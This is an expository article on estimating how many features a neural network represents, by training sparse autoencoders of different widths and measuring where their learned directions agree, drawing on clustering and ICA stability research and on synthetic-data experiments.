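# Estimating how many features a model has by comparing sparse dictionaries of different widths

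## What is being counted, and why the width of a dictionary matters

Counting the features of a neural network means estimating how many separate properties of its input the network represents at some point inside it. A property may be broad (the text is in French) or narrow (the text mentions one particular tennis player). The network's design does not specify this number. The most common tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, does not supply it either, because the researcher has to set the length of its feature list before training. In December 2022, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from an AI safety company, proposed training autoencoders with lists of several lengths and looking for the length at which their contents agree.

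### Features as directions

At any one layer, a network's response to an input is a list of numbers, one per neuron. A layer with 512 neurons gives 512 numbers, and these fix a point in a 512-dimensional space, the activation space. The working picture is that each feature has its own direction in that space. When the property is present, the activation gains a contribution along that direction, and a stronger presence makes a longer contribution. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write this as

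x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the amount of that feature on the input. Most of the amounts are zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline, "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation would add up directions for tennis, for each of the two players, for an event in England and for a decisive win, and would contain nothing along the thousands of directions that have no bearing on it. The number of directions that generated the activations is the true feature count, G.

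If every feature had its own neuron, G could not exceed the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that these networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Superposition also causes interference, because the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one also picks up some of the others.

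Three directions in a plane are enough to show this. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. We read a colour back by taking the inner product of the stored point with that colour's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. Red alone at strength t gives readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2, which become t, 0 and 0. This recovers red exactly, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out for the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. But all three colours at equal strength add up to (0, 0), which is also the point for no colour. A dark red (red at 1/3) lands on the same point as a salmon made of red at 1, green at 2/3 and blue at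 2/3. If at most two colours can be present at a time, each point has only one possible recipe.

Here G is 3 and the space has 2 dimensions, so we can't infer the number of features from the dimension. If the colours appeared one at a time, the data would lie on three rays from the origin, and anyone could count them on a plot. With hundreds of dimensions and dozens of features active together, the data doesn't form separate rays, so an algorithm has to find the directions.

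### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of J non-negative numbers:

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

W is a learned matrix, b a learned offset, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of J learned directions plus a constant:

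x̂ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_J·d_J + c

Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which for non-negative z comes to

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_J), averaged over inputs.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, which grows with total activation and is weighted by λ. The penalty only works if the directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the length of a direction, halve its activation, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give this as their reason for normalising each direction. TopK autoencoders control sparsity without the penalty by keeping the k largest values on each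 input and setting the rest to zero.

Each hidden unit, with its activation and direction, is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not correspond to a feature of the network. The J directions together form the dictionary, and J is its width. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A latent is dead if it does not activate over a long stretch of data, so a dictionary of width 10,000 can use far fewer latents. The seed is the random starting point of training, so any differences between two runs that are identical except for the seed are due to chance.

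Researchers have used very different widths on the same network. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single 512-neuron layer. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were alive. Neither number is an estimate of G, because the first is a chosen setting and the second depends on how the dictionary's training went as well as on the model.

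### Comparing two dictionaries

An autoencoder's latents come in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observe that shuffling them makes the weights look quite different but leaves the function and features the same. Comparing two dictionaries therefore has to begin with matching their latents' directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

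Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each direction in dictionary A, finds its closest match in dictionary B, and averages the results:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/n) · (best(a₁) + best(a₂) + … + best(aₙ))

where n is the number of directions in A and best(a) is the largest cosine between a and any direction in B. Take A to be the two axes of the plane and B the three colour directions.

| | red | green | blue | best |
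|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| a₂ = (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

The MMCS of A against B is (1.00 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.93. The MMCS of B against A is about 0.46, because red and green have matches at 1.00 and 0.87, but blue's closest match among the two axes is at −0.50. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives an example from real dictionaries. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, a latent for the word "with" had a match at a cosine of 0.99 in a dictionary of 768, while the closest match for a latent for "make sure" was at 0.35. Conjecture always measures from the smaller dictionary to the larger, so that extra directions in the larger one do not lower the average.

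Working in two dimensions inflates these scores, because a direction in the plane is rarely far from every candidate. In 512 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random candidates typically reaches a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction, so a match at 0.9 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The matched count is the number of directions in A that each have their own partner in B above some cosine threshold. Peng and colleagues compute it as the largest possible one-to-one matching, with a default threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, the two axes have a matched count of 2 against the colours. If we replace the vertical axis with a direction only 20 degrees from the horizontal one, both directions in A are close to red and the MMCS rises to 0.97. The matched count drops to 1, because only one of them can have red as its partner. A dictionary full of near-copies can therefore have a high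 MMCS but few distinct directions.

An average also hides how the matches are spread. If 50 of 100 directions match at 1.0 and the other 50 at 0.3, the MMCS is 0.65, the same as if all 100 matched at 0.65. But the matched count at a threshold of 0.7 is 50 in the first case and zero in the second. The first case is the realistic one, since *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* shows that best-match cosines from a language model cluster near 0.3 and near 1.

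The matched count has its own weakness, the threshold. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of nearly 46 degrees, so a direction exactly halfway between two perpendicular features would pass as a match for one of them. In principle, the pairing rule matters too. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports the count under three rules: any match above the threshold, only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour, and a greedy pairing that starts from the closest pair. The choice may matter less in practice, since Paulo and Belrose found that most latents were paired with their nearest neighbour even when the pairing was chosen to maximise average similarity.

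Chance alone can lower any of these scores. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. Only 42% of the latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary, under a strict test that required matching by encoder and by decoder to give the same partner.

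### What goes wrong at the wrong width

A dictionary narrower than G cannot give every feature a direction. It may leave out rare features or merge features that tend to occur together. Peng and colleagues illustrate merging with a person who has a very small vocabulary, sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and coins the word "sidewalktree". Using one word instead of two works until the person has to describe a tree standing alone.

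Dictionary width matters most to researchers who want a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose recount that some hope to use such a list to check safety properties, for instance that the model will never lie. If the dictionary is too narrow, failing to find a worrying latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature.

Excess width uses more compute. Shi and colleagues estimate that one open collection of autoencoders took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. The surplus latents may also die (stop activating) or duplicate others. Worse for a feature count, they may split a feature into narrower ones (feature splitting) or activate in place of a more general latent on some of the inputs where it should activate (feature absorption).

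### Why reconstruction error does not reveal the count

Widening a dictionary until it reconstructs the activations well does not guard against choosing too many directions. A wider dictionary can always copy a narrower one and leave the extra latents unused, so the best achievable error can only fall or stay level as the width J grows.

Low error does not show that the directions are right, either. The three colours can also be rebuilt from four directions: right, left, up and down. Every point in the plane is an exact non-negative sum of at most two of these, so the error is zero. But only one of the four directions, red, is correct, and the count is four instead of three. Only sparsity reveals the mistake. Pure green needs one latent in the true dictionary and two in this one, with a total activity of 1.37 instead of 1. Conjecture found the same problem in autoencoders trained on artificial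 data. When the L1 penalty was too low, they reached low reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated activations with about 20 features active at a time, and trained autoencoders with the correct width and L0. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs they tried reached about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. A researcher who didn't know the true directions could not have used that score to tell which dictionary was best. When all features were equally common, one of the other designs explained about 0.67 of the variance but found only 3 of the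 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

Even a nearly perfect score for variance explained can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In such a model, a dictionary that misses a third of the remaining variance loses about 0.03 percentage points and can still score 99.96%. Separate runs also reconstructed the dominant direction from different latents. Of the 50 most important latents in one run, 47 on average had no match in another.

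### Two assumptions behind any count

Features can only be counted if they are separate, and the usual assumption is that each one is a single direction. A property that varies smoothly might instead lie along a curve in activation space. Shi and colleagues cite a counting task in which the representation is curved and the dictionary's directions divide it into pieces. The number of pieces then depends partly on the dictionary.

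The other assumption is that the number of features is finite. Peng and colleagues build both assumptions into a postulate that every activation is a sum of at most K directions out of a finite set of M, their symbol for G. They prove that if the directions are independent enough and the inputs explore all combinations of features richly enough, any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions on some input. G is then the minimum width of a dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly with fewer than 2K directions on each input. The theorem does not exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more directions at a time, and it does not show that real networks satisfy the postulate. In one of their dictionaries, Peng and colleagues found a latent for music, a narrower one for jazz and a narrower one still for John Coltrane. If such chains never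 end, there is no G to estimate, and each wider dictionary can contain new directions.

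## Why dictionaries should agree at the true count

Researchers who don't know a network's true features can still compare dictionaries with each other. Conjecture bases its procedure on the idea that there is only one correct dictionary but many incorrect ones. Two training runs that both find the true features must therefore learn the same directions, while two that fail will probably learn different ones. Agreement between separately trained dictionaries would then be evidence that both are right, and the width with the most agreement would be an estimate of G.

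### The four cases

Suppose that G is 512 and that we train pairs of dictionaries from different seeds, since two identical runs would agree perfectly whatever they learned. Conjecture considers four kinds of pair, always measuring from the smaller dictionary to the larger. The widths here are illustrative.

| Smaller width | Larger width | What the dictionaries should learn | Expected MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
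| 512 | 512 | Both learn all the features | The maximum |
| 256 | 512 | The smaller learns combinations of features, or only the most common ones | Lower |
| 512 | 1,024 | Both learn all the features, and the larger has latents to spare | About the maximum |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | Both learn all the features, and both have latents to spare | High, but below the maximum |

Conjecture expects most of the spare latents to die. In the third pair, they don't lower the score, because only the larger dictionary has them. In the fourth pair, the smaller dictionary also has 512 spare latents, and their poor matches lower the average. The score therefore depends mainly on the width of the smaller dictionary, and it should rise until that width reaches G and then fall. Conjecture found a peak at the right width in its artificial data.

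The rise is less certain than the fall, because it occurs under only one of the two possibilities in the second row, when latents mix features. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so if all 256 latents are such mixtures, the MMCS is 0.71. At width 384, 256 latents could hold one feature each and the other 128 could hold two, which gives an MMCS of 0.90. But if the smaller dictionary learns only the 256 most common features, each has a perfect match in the larger dictionary, and the MMCS is 1 because missing features don't lower the score. The curve would then be flat at 1 up to width 512 and fall from there.

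Conjecture's four cases also leave out a pair in which both dictionaries are too small. In a large model, every dictionary a researcher can train might be too small. Dictionaries of 256 and 384 latents that each learn the most common features agree perfectly, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the widths are near G.

### The fall above the true count

To see how far the score should fall, take an idealised dictionary with J latents, where J is at least G. It learns all G features exactly and leaves the other J − G latents pointing in random directions. We compare it with a larger dictionary in the same condition. The G learned directions each have a match at 1. Each random direction has only the best match that chance provides, at a cosine we can call r. So

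MMCS ≈ [G + (J − G)·r] / J

The value of r depends on the number of candidates and the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For the largest of n such cosines, a standard approximation is

r ≈ √(2·ln n / d)

where n is the width of the larger dictionary. The approximation runs somewhat high at practical sizes. For 2,048 candidates in 256 dimensions it gives 0.24, while the true average is about 0.21.

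Chance agreement grows very slowly with width. By the formula, doubling r requires raising n to the fourth power, and a dictionary a thousand times wider than 2,048 would raise r only from 0.21 to about 0.3. Dimension matters more, since quadrupling it halves r. With the same 2,048 candidates in 1,024 dimensions, r is about 0.11.

For G = 512 in 256 dimensions, comparing a dictionary of 1,024 latents with one of 2,048 gives

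MMCS ≈ (512 + 512 × 0.21) / 1,024 ≈ 0.6

The table repeats the calculation for dictionaries of other widths, each compared with one twice as wide. It also shows the same pairs scored in two other ways, by averaging over live latents only and by taking the matched count at a threshold of 0.7.

| Width J | r | MMCS, all latents | MMCS, live latents | Matched count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | no spare latents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 512 |
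| 768 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 512 |
| 2,048 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 512 |

Whether the researcher sees a peak or a plateau thus depends on how they score the comparison. The MMCS falls after its peak only because the average includes dead latents. Removing them before the comparison also removes the peak, and the MMCS then stays at 1 however wide the dictionary gets. The matched count can't exceed J, so in the ideal case where narrow dictionaries learn single features, it climbs with the width and levels off at 512. A researcher would therefore look for a maximum in the MMCS over all latents, or for the point where the matched count stops growing.

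In the ideal case the two readings contain the same information. Rearranging the formula gives

G ≈ J·(MMCS − r) / (1 − r)

At width 1,024, with an MMCS of 0.605 and r = 0.21, this gives an estimate of 512 features. A single comparison between two sufficiently wide dictionaries would be enough to estimate the count, without searching for the peak.

The peak can be flatter in real dictionaries than in the ideal case. For instance, a latent may move partway towards a feature before it dies. If the 512 spare latents in the example had best matches at 0.5 instead of 0.21, the MMCS at width 1,024 would be 0.75.

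Spare latents may also survive as copies of features that other latents already represent. Conjecture expects only the most accurate copy to survive training. The L1 penalty favours an accurate copy over a poor one, but it is the same for one latent active at 1 as for two exact copies active at 0.5 each. If copies survive in both dictionaries, the MMCS stays at 1 and even one-to-one matching overcounts. For example, with two copies of every feature at width 1,024 and four at width 2,048, the matched count is 1,024 instead of 512. Merging near-identical directions within each dictionary before matching would prevent this overcounting.

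At very large widths, r affects the shape of the curve. In the example, the MMCS over all latents reaches a minimum of about 0.27 near a width of 30,000 and then rises slowly, because chance matches keep improving after the learned features have become a negligible share of the average. A small rise at a low score may therefore come from chance matches alone.

### Agreement at the wrong size

The method assumes that correct dictionaries agree, which is reasonable if training works. It also assumes that only correct dictionaries agree, which is harder to justify.

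Principal component analysis (PCA) is a counterexample. It describes data by perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance each accounts for. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out that computing more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A list of 10 components therefore matches the first 10 in a list of 50, and the same is true at every other length, so agreement can't identify a correct number of components. In sparse autoencoders, changing the width can change every direction, so agreement is at least not automatic.

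Statisticians have studied the same step in clustering, or sorting data points into groups. The most common method, k-means, places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It resembles a dictionary in which exactly one direction is active on each input, and the researcher must again choose k in advance.

In *Stability-Based Model Selection* (2002), Lange, Braun and colleagues proposed choosing the number of clusters, k, by how well separate clusterings agree. They developed the approach further in *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004). They split the data into random halves, cluster each half separately, and use the clustering of one half to predict the groups in the other. They then renumber the groups to match as well as possible and count the points where the prediction and the actual clustering disagree. They repeat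 this for many splits and choose the k with the least disagreement.

The scores need correcting for chance here too. Random labels disagree on about half the points with two groups and about nine tenths with ten, so Lange and colleagues divide each score by the score for random labels. On gene measurements from 72 leukaemia samples, three clusters were the most stable, and they matched the three known types of the disease for 66 of the samples.

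Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed why such successes don't establish the general rule. They proved that if the quantity a clustering method minimises has a unique best solution, the method becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not k is the right number. Their simplest example is data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. This data has no clusters, but for any k the best k-means solution cuts the interval into k equal pieces, so every k is stable.

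Their other example is closer to the case of one latent too many. The data lie evenly on two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and k is 3, so one interval gets one centre and the other gets two. An interval of length 4 has an average squared distance of 1.33 with one centre and 0.33 with two. If each interval holds half the data, the overall average is 0.83 whichever one we split, so different samples give different answers and the result is unstable. If the right-hand interval holds 52% of the data instead, the average is 0.81 when we split that interval and 0.85 when we split the left-hand one. Given enough data, every run then splits the right-hand interval, and three clusters are stable although there are only two. The instability at k = 3 came from the symmetry of the data, and real data are rarely symmetric.

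The same thing could happen to dictionaries. With G + 1 latents, using the extra latent to split one particular feature may reduce the loss most, perhaps a common feature that takes several forms. If so, well-trained runs will all split that feature in the same way and agree on G + 1 directions. With G − 1 latents, merging the two features that most often occur together may increase the loss least, and every run will then merge the same two.

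Comparing dictionaries of different widths catches merged features, which comparing seeds at a single width can miss. Two dictionaries of the same width can agree perfectly on a merged direction, but a wider dictionary with room for both features separates them, and the match drops to about 0.71. Comparing widths doesn't help with splitting, because the pieces of a consistently split feature can reappear in every wider dictionary and look just like features.

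### The case for stability

Von Luxburg, who helped prove the theorem, gives the fullest reply to it in the overview *Clustering stability* (2010). Part of the reply concerns finite samples. The overview summarises results by Shamir and Tishby, who showed that disagreement can shrink to zero for every k but at different rates. If disagreement is 1/√n for one k and 5/√n for another, where n is the number of data points, both vanish as n grows, but the second is always five times the first. Disagreement tends to be larger when the boundaries between clusters run through dense regions, which happens when k is too large and a boundary has to cut through a real cluster.

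The other part concerns the algorithm, and von Luxburg considers it more important. The theorem describes a method that always finds the best solution, but k-means in practice starts from random centres and often gets stuck at a worse one, which can make runs disagree when the number of centres is wrong. If there are two well-separated clusters and three centres, with at least one starting in each cluster, the third tends to stay in the cluster where it started. About half the runs therefore split one cluster and half split the other, whereas with two centres all the runs agree.

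This reply applies quite well to sparse autoencoders, since their training also starts at random and different seeds give noticeably different dictionaries. Where a spare latent ends up may depend on where it started, even if one place would be best. But imperfect training also lowers agreement at the right width. The clustering result depends on choosing the starting centres carefully, so that each true cluster gets one when k is right. Nobody has a comparable way to start one latent near each of several thousand unknown features.

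Von Luxburg reports that clustering results tend to be unstable when k, the number of centres, is too large and stable when it is right, but can be either when it is too small. In one example, k-means with two centres nearly always merged the same two of three equally weighted clusters. When one cluster held 60% of the data, the merged pair varied from run to run. The most stable k can therefore be too low, and the largest k before stability breaks down is a safer estimate. For dictionaries, too, the fall in agreement past the peak is better evidence of the true count than the rise before it.

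The second limit is scale. Von Luxburg expects these results to hold for around 10 clusters but not for around 100, and calls the question of whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". A language model may have thousands or millions of features, so the theory is more an analogy for the dictionary method than a guarantee that it works. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can link the stability measured on a finite sample to its true value.

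Instability rises with k even in data with no clusters, so some clustering researchers repeat the analysis on scrambled data as a baseline. This method does carry over to dictionaries. One would shuffle each coordinate of the activations independently across inputs, train dictionaries on the shuffled data, and compare their agreement curve with the original one. This baseline would include agreement that training produces from data without the original features, whereas the formula for r covers only latents that stay at random directions. Von Luxburg reports that normalising against a baseline often made no difference in practice, but she had not studied this thoroughly.

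### Choosing the number of components

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) resembles sparse autoencoders more closely than clustering does, because it approximates each data point as a sum of several learned patterns. The number of patterns is fixed in advance, and each is added in a non-negative amount. Stability alone can be trivial in NMF, as it is in clustering when a method puts everything in one group and so always gives the same result. A variant called NMFk, described in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026), therefore considers reconstruction accuracy as well as stability.

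Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, used NMF to describe where 4,345 genes are active in the mouse brain. They ran it 100 times for each number of patterns from 8 to 30 and matched the patterns one-to-one between runs. Instability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest at 11 patterns (0.02), slightly higher at 12 and 13 (0.04 and 0.03), and 0.14 at 30. Most of the 11 patterns corresponded to recognisable regions or combinations of regions, but this most stable solution also included one pattern spread over the whole brain, which Cahill and colleagues think represents noise.

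Sometimes agreement falls gradually, which gives a range for the true count rather than a single number. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) compares patterns learned from two halves of a collection of face images, with noise added to one half. Agreement began to fall at 72 patterns, and at 108 there were about as many poor matches as good ones.

The most informative test comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources, such as individual voices in recordings of a crowded room. Applied to gene activity, it finds groups of genes that rise and fall together. In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017) ran ICA 100 times at each size from 2 to 100 components, on data from 37 cancer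 studies. Average stability fell as the number of components grew, but in the largest breast cancer data set the ten most stable components hardly changed. Similarly, when a dictionary keeps its stable directions and gains poor ones, the average MMCS falls while the matched count stays about the same. Kairov, Cantini and colleagues choose the largest size before a large share of the components becomes unstable, which was 29 for the breast cancer data set.

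McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021) tried this rule on four collections of bacterial data in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*. They could check the results because biologists already know many of the groups of genes that bacteria switch on and off together. They also matched components between sizes, much as Conjecture matches dictionaries, and found that once a component appeared, it nearly always persisted at larger sizes. But the stability rule yielded no size for two of the collections. For the other two, it seemed to pick sizes that were too small, because the number of components matching known gene groups was still rising.

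Stability didn't filter out surplus components at the upper end either. As the size grew, McConn and colleagues found more and more single-gene components, in which one gene had over twice the weight of any other. They regarded these as a sign that the data had been split too finely. In the largest collection, nearly all the new components beyond a size of 500 were single-gene. They had all passed a stability test, because the procedure kept only components that recurred across 100 random starts. McConn and colleagues' rule chooses the size at which the number of persistent components equals the number that are not single-gene. It gave the most consistent results on the four collections, but it relies on a recognisable sign of over-splitting that stability doesn't provide.

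## Running the comparison on data with a known answer

Clustering and ICA give only indirect evidence about dictionaries. For a direct test, researchers generate the activations themselves. They pick G directions, decide how often each one is active, and add up the active ones for each input. They can then run the width comparison as if they didn't know G and compare the resulting estimate with G.

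### The procedure

Conjecture trained a grid of dictionaries and compared each one with all the larger ones. The steps below add repeated seeds, one-to-one matching and a correction for chance, which come from later work and from neighbouring fields.

1. Choose a range of widths. Doubling the width at each step covers a wide range cheaply: seven widths reach from 128 to 8,192. The range should extend well beyond the expected count, because a curve that is still rising at its last point gives at best a lower bound. Finer steps can wait until the rough position of the bend is clear.

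2. Choose several sparsity settings for each width. A single setting would need far fewer runs, but Conjecture found that the best L1 penalty changes with the width, so a poor penalty could look like a wrong width. In a TopK dictionary, k takes the penalty's place. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied k on data with exactly 8 of 40 features active. Recovery was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it, so they suggest erring on the high side, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a check that doesn't require the true features. On data with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the directions within a dictionary overlapped least when its L0 was close to the true one.

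3. Train two or three dictionaries from different seeds at every combination. The spread between seeds shows which differences between widths are too small to matter. Song and colleagues found two or three runs enough for a stable average. Seven widths, five sparsity settings and three seeds make 105 runs.

4. Set the dead latents aside and note how many there are. The choice here is how long a latent must stay inactive to count as dead. Conjecture used 500 batches of 256 inputs in its synthetic tests, or 128,000 inputs. On a real network, a window that short would remove most latents for features that occur once in a million inputs.

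5. Match every dictionary to each larger one with the same sparsity setting. Comparing only neighbouring widths is quicker, but comparing with all the larger ones shows which directions persist. One-to-one matching is more reliable than nearest-neighbour matching but slower: Song and colleagues needed a few hours of computing to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

6. Plot the MMCS and the matched count against the width of the smaller dictionary. The MMCS should include the dead latents, since it has no peak without them. For the matched count, a threshold of 0.9 is safer than 0.7, which lets equal mixtures of two features pass. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the same true feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about c². Agreement of 0.9 between dictionaries then corresponds to about 0.95 with the truth.

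7. Correct for chance. The formula for r costs nothing to compute, while the more thorough baseline from shuffled data doubles the number of runs. At a threshold of 0.9, the correction matters mainly for the MMCS.

8. Read the estimate from the height at which the matched count levels off, and use the fall in the MMCS as a cross-check.

The last step matters because the true count will rarely be one of the widths on the grid. Suppose that G is 700 in 256 dimensions, that narrow dictionaries learn the most common features, and that spare latents point in random directions. Comparing each dictionary with one twice as wide would give these values:

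| Width J | MMCS, all latents | Matched count |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.00 | 256 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 0.75 | 700 |
| 2,048 | 0.49 | 700 |

The MMCS shows only that the number of features is between 512 and 1,024. The matched count levels off at 700, which is the correct number. A researcher who used the dictionary width at which the matched count levels off, instead of the matched count itself, would answer 1,024.

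### The 2022 experiment and its repeats

Conjecture generated 512 features as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. On average, 5 features were active on each input, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature was active fell exponentially from the first feature to the last. Conjecture also correlated these probabilities, but once they were set, each feature switched on or off independently. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a dictionary merges features that tend to occur together.

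The autoencoders used ReLU and an L1 penalty. Conjecture varied the penalty at the correct width of 512 and compared the learned directions with the true ones. They matched well for penalties from roughly 0.03 to 0.3.

Conjecture then varied the width and found nearly complete recovery from 512 to 4,096 latents, or one to eight times the true count, with a slow decline as the dictionaries grew. The recovery score uses only the best match for each true feature, so a dictionary with thousands of surplus latents can still score well. The result shows that a researcher who overshoots the width still gets the features, but the score barely differs between 512 and 4,096 latents, even though it is calculated using the true features.

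When Conjecture compared each dictionary with the larger ones, their agreement, measured by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), was highest when the smaller dictionary had the right width and a good sparsity penalty. Dead latents began to appear above that width.

This test was favourable because the grid included the exact true width, so the peak could fall on it. Conjecture also says that real activations, unlike its data, may contain background noise and features spread over a range of directions, and that frequencies may vary more widely. It thought two features per dimension might be too few.

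Three of the researchers, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, changed two of these conditions in early 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. They kept 512 features but used eight times as many features as dimensions, which implies 64 dimensions. They also made the frequencies follow a power law, which has a longer tail of uncommon features than an exponential. They kept the number of dead latents and the agreement with larger dictionaries as signals, and dropped a third based on the loss. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* reports that plots from the new synthetic data looked much more like those from a tiny language model than the 2022 synthetic plots had, and attributes the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained autoencoders.

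Logan Riggs and a colleague independently replicated the synthetic experiments in June 2023 and published their code. They compared each dictionary with at most two larger ones at the same penalty, rather than with all of them. In a follow-up, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers*, they describe similarity to larger dictionaries as a core indicator that a dictionary has learned the correct features in synthetic data. Their replication makes a coding error in the original unlikely, but they generated their data in the same way, so it doesn't extend the result to harder data.

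### Does agreement follow recovery?

The comparison is only useful if dictionaries agree more when they recover the true features better. Song and colleagues tested this by using the same score to compare a dictionary with the true features and to compare dictionaries from two training runs. The score is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one matching of features.

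In the simplest test, 16 features share 8 dimensions, exactly 3 are active on each input, and the dictionaries have the correct width of 16. TopK dictionaries, trained with the correct k, scored 0.97 against the true features. The scores of standard dictionaries with an L1 penalty rose to 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both types, agreement between runs tracked this score throughout training and ended at a similar value. A researcher who didn't know the true features could therefore have seen from agreement alone that the TopK dictionaries were better and that the standard ones got worse late in training.

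By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 on this measure. The standard dictionaries' score of 0.63 is therefore hardly better than chance, although it looks like partial success.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why TopK dictionaries should agree. Suppose that no two different combinations of k directions in a dictionary ever produce the same point. If two dictionaries with this property both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs exactly, using k latents for each input, they must contain the same directions up to order, length and sign. This explains why agreement is possible, but no real training run comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. For a dictionary of width J, the set of inputs in the theorem contains k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from J. For 3 latents out of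 16, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 inputs, though Song and colleagues' own experiment succeeded with 50,000. For 5 out of 512, it is about 4 × 10²³.

Song and colleagues then trained TopK dictionaries of the wrong width. With 80 features and 160 latents, the score against the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the first score averages over the 80 best pairs, while the second averages over all 160 latents, including the surplus ones. So agreement between runs falls when the dictionary has more latents than there are features, even though the dictionary still contains the features, as Conjecture's argument predicts.

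The surplus latents didn't behave as Conjecture expected, though. When the latents were ranked by their similarity to a true feature, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th, so many of the surplus latents had become near-copies of features. TopK has no L1 penalty to remove these copies, so merging near-identical directions before matching is especially worthwhile in TopK dictionaries.

With 800 features and only 80 latents, the scores were 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. A nearly identical experiment in 20 dimensions gave 0.74 and 0.62. By the same kind of calculation as before, random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 and 0.53, so these very narrow dictionaries had learned little that would count as a match. The results of the three tests are consistent with a peak at the right width, but they are not points on one curve, because the tests have different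 numbers of features. Song and colleagues caution against comparing the two mismatched cases directly.

They also found that agreement can change when recovery doesn't. They divided the 800 features into groups and, for each input, drew all the active features from a single group. As they increased the number of groups from 1 to 100, agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while the score against the truth stayed near 0.74. A difference in agreement of a few hundredths between two widths could therefore reflect how features occur together in the data rather than how close either width is to G.

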